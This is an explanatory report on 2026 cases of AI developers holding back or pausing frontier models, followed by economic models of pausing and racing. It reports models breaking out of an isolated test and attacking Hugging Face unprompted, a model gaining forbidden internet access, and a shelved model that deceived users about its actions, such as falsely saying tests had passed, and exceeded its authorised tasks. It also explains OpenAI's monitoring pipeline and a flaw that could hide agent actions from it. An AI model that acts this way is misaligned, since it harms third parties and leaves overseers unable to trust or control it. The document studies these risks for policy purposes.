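In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested the model's ability to find security flaws. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a flaw, and left it to work. To avoid finding the same flaw repeatedly, they assigned different files to different copies of the model. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. In OpenBSD, an operating system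 known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered this flaw also produced several dozen other findings and cost less than $20,000 in total.

Mythos Preview could find flaws, which can help the people who repair them, but it could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

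Anthropic held the model back mainly because it feared misuse. It had not deliberately trained the model to attack computers; the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Limited understanding of what training would produce helped to create the problem, but Anthropic decided to hold the model back because tests had shown what it could do. The company seems to have acted on its own judgement rather than under a rule, since none of the four thresholds in its February policy concerned cyberattacks.

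A company might exaggerate the danger of its product to make it sound impressive, so outside tests matter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, examined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged Claude Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits. AISI, which tests AI for the British government, also found the model a step up from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In later tests, a newer version broke through a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the testers had given the model initial access, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended targets.

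### Who got Mythos, and when everyone else did

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defence, and Anthropic wanted them to share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements.

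The purpose was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By June the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found so far. By June Anthropic was discussing with outside organisations how to review and repair many more of the flaws in open-source software.

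Anthropic made a wider release conditional on developing safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed such safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 shared its underlying model with a new restricted version, Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards sent risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, including some from people doing legitimate work, to a less capable model.

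Anthropic, the American and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, so it relied on making jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and on monitoring use so that it could stop attacks quickly. Anthropic itself decided that the new safeguards were good enough, though a week earlier it had spoken of safeguards that would "prevent" misuse, which is a higher standard.

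Three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the cause was a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

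The government had good reason to worry about jailbreaks, but it did not explain its order, so Anthropic, unlike the makers of the grounded Comet and 737 MAX, had no clear fault to repair. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

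In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, but OpenAI was already close. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke through the simulated company network in three of ten attempts, half as often as the newer version of Mythos Preview. On a set of hacking tasks shorter than the network simulation, both models solved nearly all of the longest ones. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by 12 June, when Anthropic said it could find the same flaws as the disputed jailbreak. Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival in hacking ability was therefore about two months, or perhaps less.

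OpenAI also gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its most capable cyber models, so Anthropic did not have to compete with a rival that sold the same abilities without safeguards. Both companies could keep most of their customers while holding back a few dangerous functions. This kind of restraint costs them much less revenue than a pause would, and it has lasted longer. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals, who had to apply for the one that suited their work.

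## OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release in 2026

Restricting access to a model protects the public from misuse by its users, but not from harm the model causes while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test broke into another company's computers. By the end of November OpenAI had paused training twice, cancelled the release of one model, released two others, and asked rival laboratories to agree on common limits.

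| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI halts some of its research |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "Critical" cyber ability in a forthcoming model, Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| Around the start of September | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Astra |
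| 20 September | A second pause begins |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and proposes limits for all leading laboratories |

### An attack nobody had ordered

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that it had not released. It had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show everything they could do, and relied on isolation to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past that isolation and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports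 that they also hacked four other services.

The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They had identified it as a possible source of models and data that would help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI had given them that goal but had not intended them to pursue it this way.

The attack was a warning event that exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* set no threshold for models' tendency to undermine safeguards, and it required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", yet the model helped attack other companies before anyone outside OpenAI could misuse it this way.

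Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents at about the same time. Those developers had given their models internet access, deliberately or by mistake, so ABC News describes OpenAI's incident as the only one in which a model escaped from a closed test. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that every defender should have broad access to AI. This view suits his company's business, which depends on developers sharing models openly. He was right that secrecy would have been harmful here, because the victims needed to know what had happened.

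### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research systems on tasks that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. A model reaches that threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

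OpenAI had run only preliminary tests, so it acted on the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold. In March 2019, by contrast, the FAA kept the 737 MAX flying because it lacked proof that the aircraft's two crashes had a common cause. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

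After a short delay, OpenAI introduced the model as GPT-6 Astra around the start of September, and the company's own safety assessment described a significant increase in cyber ability, according to Outlook Business. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside OpenAI. OpenAI could thus release a model that might have "Critical" ability if it had adequate safeguards, and the company's leaders decided what was adequate, with oversight from a committee of the board.

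Outside tests later supported the concern about Astra's abilities. In December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI thought the result supported a "Critical" rating even though the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access.

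### What the first pause involved and what it cost

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI published its fullest account of the summer, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and when those tasks involve running programs and using online tools, the model can do damage during training, long before customers use it.

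OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. It hoped these would provide more evidence that the safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. The biologists of 1974 had also begun their moratorium without setting a criterion for ending it, although they had planned an international meeting.

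Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It then required monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. If they find something worrying, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to either establish that it is a false alarm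 or pause the activity. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so this system is better at limiting incidents than at preventing them.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to adjusting it). The proportion varies widely between tasks. Because it covers only monitored inference, it does not mean that OpenAI spends a fifth of all its computing power on safety.

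The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements, but did not say how much money they cost. Many tasks involving Astra remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because stopping safety research would have delayed the evidence needed to end the pause.

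### The second pause

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again on 20 September, after one of its research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The company said it had contained the incident.

In August OpenAI had described new controls meant to ensure that no single breach would give a model unauthorised access to the internet. It was still introducing them when the September incident happened, so the incident does not prove that they were badly designed. It does suggest that OpenAI resumed work before its containment was reliable, much as BOAC put the Comet back into service in March 1954 after repairing every fault its advisers had thought of. The security specialist Matthew Rosenquist argued in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI* (2026) that AI companies' technical brilliance had not given them the cybersecurity experience they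 needed.

OpenAI responded more thoroughly this time. It barred internet access and built offline environments for training and testing, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, and its developers have since released corrected versions.

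OpenAI had agents attack the new environments, then repaired the environments and only then resumed training. This was a much clearer way to end a pause than waiting for an unspecified amount of evidence. But the agents could report only the flaws they were able to find, and a more capable model may find others, so OpenAI will have to repeat this process with each new generation of models.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it actually used, but they had not verified the repairs. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised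 activity involving its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

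The model was deceptive about its own actions. For example, a dishonest agent asked to repair some software and test the result might report that the tests had passed when it had never run them. The programmer can discover this by comparing the report with a record of what the agent did, but few customers have time to check every report, and agents are useful largely because people can leave them to work alone.

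An agent exceeds its authority when it does something without permission, even if it is trying to help. An agent asked to repair one program might alter another, or use a password it came across. The attack on Hugging Face was an extreme case of this failure. Overstepping is worse when the agent also misreports what it did, because it is then hard to catch.

Little is publicly known about how OpenAI measured either one. It ran the tests itself and judged the results against its own standards, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much less trustworthy than its predecessor or only slightly below a strict pass mark.

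Even so, this is the clearest case so far of a leading AI company cancelling a release because of how a model behaved. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it feared what people would do with it, so it could still offer the model to users it trusted. Limiting GPT-6.1 Astra to trusted users would not have fixed its dishonesty.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation probably delayed its next model by about a month. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The evidence for cancelling GPT-6.1 was probably stronger than the evidence for releasing its successor. A model that misbehaves when its developer is watching will probably misbehave elsewhere, but good behaviour in a test is less informative if the model may have recognised the test.

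### Safety cases before training

On the day the news about GPT-6.1 broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a justification for using a system in one particular setting. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory. One supporting claim might be that the model cannot reach the internet, with the results of attempted escapes as evidence. Another might be that monitors would notice an escape, and a third that staff could stop it in time. A reviewer can then see which claim is weakest.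 After an incident like September's, the first supporting claim would need new evidence before training could continue.

Requiring a safety case would shift the burden of proof to the developer. OpenAI had paused after accidents, whereas a developer that needs a safety case must justify each training run in advance, as an aircraft maker must justify a design before the aircraft carries passengers. But the aircraft maker has a finished design that engineers can take apart and test, while the developer would be arguing about a model whose training was unfinished and that might acquire unexpected abilities during it.

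OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate incidents in which models misbehave.

Another weakness of the scheme is that its safeguards may not be independent. OpenAI relies on monitoring, alignment and security to reinforce one another, and it expects AI models to do most of the security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models share blind spots with the models they guard, several safeguards could fail at once. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and models trained in similar ways may do so too. A convincing safety case would have to show that such joint failures are unlikely, which would require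 a better understanding of the models.

### A limit that rivals would share

OpenAI acted alone during these months, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards and that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". This position was more demanding than the 2025 clause that let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival was careless.

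Many AI employees also wanted coordination. On 28 July more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a pause, and argued that no single company or country could slow development alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further, comparing an AI-driven "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and saying that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

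In September Lehane called for mandatory American safety rules and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human help. He wrote that this was not yet happening, although AI agents could already do some work that would take skilled researchers several days.

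The most specific proposal came on 22 November from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested that developers agree not to build models beyond a certain level until people could better understand and monitor them. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that he would set the level partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

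To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text of *n* tokens and records the probability, *p*, that the model assigns to each correct token before seeing it. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all *n* tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

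Earlier thresholds required developers to decide which dangerous abilities to look for. Pachocki writes that he does not know what the next abilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them. A general measure is a good way to deal with this, because it could trigger caution even if nobody had tested for a dangerous ability. He also suggests that developers could pass the limit once they had learned enough to reach a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to methods that monitor a model's written reasoning.

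But perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out on the same day. Models divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic's use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is ln 2, or about 0.69. The predictions are equally good, but the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's range.

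Testers could solve this by measuring prediction per character on the same unpublished text. A harder problem is that perplexity does not measure behaviour. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, and testers would have to rely heavily on those.

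Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal company policy on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, can surpass people. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

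OpenAI's proposal left the most important details open. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI set neither the exact threshold nor a way to pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows the title of OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, because it cannot stop any lab until the threshold is set. It is too harsh on the principle, since certification works in much the same way and has kept neural networks out of flight controls for years.

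### How much did OpenAI give up?

One pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days. By comparison, regulators grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months, and the moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted seven months. Smaller-scale training continued during the summer, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses. The pauses gave engineers time to repair containment, but hardly enough to learn why the models had behaved as they did.

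Still, a delay of a few weeks matters more in AI than in aviation. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking ability that spring had been about two months at most. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company can easily check how much.

OpenAI's August account gives no figures for its total computing power, so it is hard to rule out completely that the company was short of it and would have had to delay its largest run anyway. Pausing a training run does free chips for other work, such as serving customers. But monitoring uses a lot of extra computing power, so a company that merely wanted to save it would have had little reason to add monitoring.

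Publicity is another possible motive. Announcing that a forthcoming model may be dangerously powerful also advertises it, and OpenAI gave the news about Astra to Axios first. Publicity explains the August announcement better than OpenAI's other actions. The company gained nothing obvious from telling more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity, or from admitting that a model had gained internet access again after OpenAI had promised stronger controls.

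The most serious objection is that OpenAI wrote the tests, set the standards and decided when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* by mid-August. OpenAI had good reasons to change the old rules, which had not accounted for the July attack, but a company that can revise its rules during an emergency can loosen them as easily as tighten them. Lehane conceded much of this when he wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for independent verification.

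### Rivals and the White House

Anthropic also called for a slowdown, even though in February it had dropped its promise to pause alone. The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic had argued that a careful developer achieves little by stopping while others continue. But a company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing until others agree. A private agreement between competitors to slow down might also attract the attention of competition authorities, which is one reason to involve the government.

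President Trump refused to slow AI development. On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. The accord's title therefore does not refer to the far more capable systems that worry Altman and Brockman.

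Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, the accord's first deadline (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could help with the problem of companies choosing their own tests if they can see the results and publish what they find. But because the accord is voluntary, neither the auditors nor anyone else can order a company to stop, which is the power that made the aircraft groundings effective.

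## When waiting pays, and how rivals change the calculation

OpenAI halted some of its training for a total of about three and a half weeks during 2026. Whether a delay like that is worthwhile depends mainly on what the developer learns during it and what rivals do in the meantime. Economists began studying the first factor in the 1970s, in work on wild land.

### What a delay can buy

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. An owner who builds can't get the wilderness back, so if better information is coming, waiting lets the owner use it while both choices are still open. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the same idea. Economists call the benefit of waiting "quasi-option value", which according to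 the OECD requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more before taking it.

Suppose a technology earns 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it at all causes irreversible harm worth 150. Deploying it now earns 20 and causes an expected harm of 15, so it is worth 5. The developer could instead spend the first period on a test that always detects the danger. There is a 90% chance that the technology passes and earns 10 in the second period. Otherwise, the developer drops it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

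Real tests miss some dangerous cases. If the test catches only a share *q* of them, there is a 0.1(1 − *q*) chance that the developer will deploy a dangerous technology after testing it, for a net loss of 140. Waiting is then worth 9 − 14(1 − *q*), which exceeds 5 only if *q* is more than about 0.71. That may be hard to reach with AI models, which can sometimes recognise a test. If the test catches half the dangerous cases, waiting is worth just 2. With no test at all, a developer who waits still faces the same risk but has only one period of income to offset it. Its best choice would then be to give up and earn nothing, so delay without learning has no value here.

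The result also depends on the harm being large and permanent. If the harm were less than 110, deploying at once would be better than waiting for even the perfect test. If the harm were instead 75 per period and stopped as soon as the developer withdrew the technology, the developer could run the test while using the technology. That would be worth 10 − 7.5 + 9 = 11.5, more than the 9 from waiting.

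Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the value of learning with the case for waiting. Learning during a delay never makes the delay worth less, but deploying at once may still be better. For example, the half-reliable test raises the value of waiting from 0 to 2, but deploying at once is worth 5. Arrow and Fisher had already made the same point when they wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

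### A rival who will not wait

Now suppose a rival is about to deploy the same technology, and that any harm will fall equally on both developers, whichever of them causes it. If the rival deploys, a careful developer cannot prevent the harm by waiting and only loses 10 in income, so waiting is worth −5 and deploying is worth 5. The table shows the developer's result in each case, assuming a perfect test.

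| | Rival waits | Rival deploys at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 9 | −5 |
| **Developer deploys at once** | 5 | 5 |

Both would be better off waiting, and if each trusts the other to wait, neither gains by going first. But by the same arithmetic as for the test, the developer should wait only if it is more than about 71% sure that its rival will too. The problem gets worse if going first also wins the rival's customers. Once that bonus exceeds 4, deploying is better whatever the rival does, so trust alone no longer helps. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

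Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs meet certain conditions. The paper's theorems have computer-checked proofs, but these cannot show that real companies face such payoffs. Dasdan also shows that rivals can sustain cooperation if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the bonus is 6, so that going first alone earns 11, and a developer that does so permanently loses the other's cooperation. It gains 2 now and loses 4 in every later round, so it will keep waiting as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Cooperation lasts only if rivals can detect cheating and no developer can win so decisively that there is no next round.

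Several other things could make waiting worthwhile again:

- An agreement, or a rule that binds both developers, would give each of them 9. Certification does this for aircraft makers.
- Liability could work even if the rival went ahead. A developer that expected to pay more than 110 if its own product proved dangerous would prefer to wait for the test.
- A developer might influence its rival by example, though in this case it would need a better than 71% chance of succeeding.

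The harm may also not be fully shared. An unsafe airliner mostly kills the people on board, so its maker has good reason to test it even if a competitor is careless. In the example, waiting is still better than deploying, even with a rival, if the developer's own product would cause more than about 73% of the total harm.

### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse possible catastrophe does not necessarily make developers in a race more careful. In Tan's model, two countries or companies race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and it gains a prize *V*. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss *D*.

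If the winner takes everything, the leader expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect a developer's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

With *π* at 0.9, *D* at 150 and *I* at 9, a developer would race for any prize above 10 but would expect an overall loss unless the prize was above about 27. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A planner who counted both sides' losses would wait for a prize of about 43. Doubling *D* raises the break-even point and the planner's threshold, but the developer would still race for any prize above 10.

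The algebra is sound, but the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon instead covers the period before a race begins. Tan reports that cooperation is stable in that model when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The size of the catastrophe can therefore still deter people who believe their rivals might stop too.

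Developers who consider themselves unusually careful have another reason to race. Suppose a developer expects a 10% chance of catastrophe from its own system and 20% from its rival's. Deploying first then seems to avoid an expected loss of 15, which is more than the expected loss of 9 from deploying, so the developer would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Its rival may also believe that its own system is the safer one. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause.

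Tan's main remedies are a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification, and an agreement to share the winnings. With the figures above, closing the gap completely would take a deposit of 300, twice the loss from the catastrophe, or giving the loser about 38% of the winnings. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit that large when the catastrophe is global ruin. A smaller deposit would still make developers somewhat more cautious.

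### One mistaken actor is enough

Even without competition, restraint can fail because people disagree about the risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each judges independently whether a project would do more good than harm, and any one of them can carry it out. Whether the project goes ahead then depends on the most optimistic judgement, which is likely to be too optimistic.

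If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 0.1, that chance is 41% for five actors and 88% for twenty. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and one landowner did because he thought a few would "do little harm".

The simplest remedy is to share evidence and decide together. If the five actors held a majority vote and obeyed it, three of them would have to make the mistake, which has a less than 1% chance of happening. Bostrom and colleagues give the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA as an example of scientists leaving a decision to the group. Where a vote is impossible, an actor can ask why everyone else has held back, and go ahead only if the case still looks strong.

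These calculations assume that people make their mistakes independently. Scientists who have read the same papers may all make the same mistake, and then voting helps much less. The curse can also work in reverse. If any one actor can block a project, the most pessimistic actor decides, and a harmless experiment may never happen.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. The case for deferring to others is stronger when a mistake would be permanent, since a group that wrongly holds back can usually change its mind.

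### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity". At the maximum level of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

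When two teams have an enmity of 1 and *μ* is 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, because both choose complete safety. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, so cutting safety would endanger a success it might have had without doing so. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, because it will probably win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it will choose. At an enmity of 1, a team that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

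Halving the enmity cuts the two risks to about 19% and 23%. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams at the original enmity, it is 60% even if no team knows anything about capabilities.

The model does not show that AI companies should keep their progress secret, because its teams cannot make agreements, and an agreement needs some way to check that everyone is keeping it. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while rivals are far from the finish, since a leader can see that it has time for safety work. Near the end, monitoring might make a team that is about to lose rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring is therefore safer when combined with a rule or a shared prize than on its own.

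### What makes companies more likely to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, identify five factors that help companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Most of them correspond to something in the earlier table:

- **High trust:** each company expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, like the 9 that each developer gets when both wait.
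- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not. In the table it ends up with −5, which is a serious loss.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by breaking ranks while others cooperate, so the bonus for going first is small.
- **Shared downside:** all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Shared downside gives companies a reason to want an agreement, but Tan's model suggests that it will not hold them back once they expect the others to go ahead. Low exposure is easier to arrange. If a company pauses for two weeks rather than two years and its rivals do not follow, it will have lost little and learned something about them.

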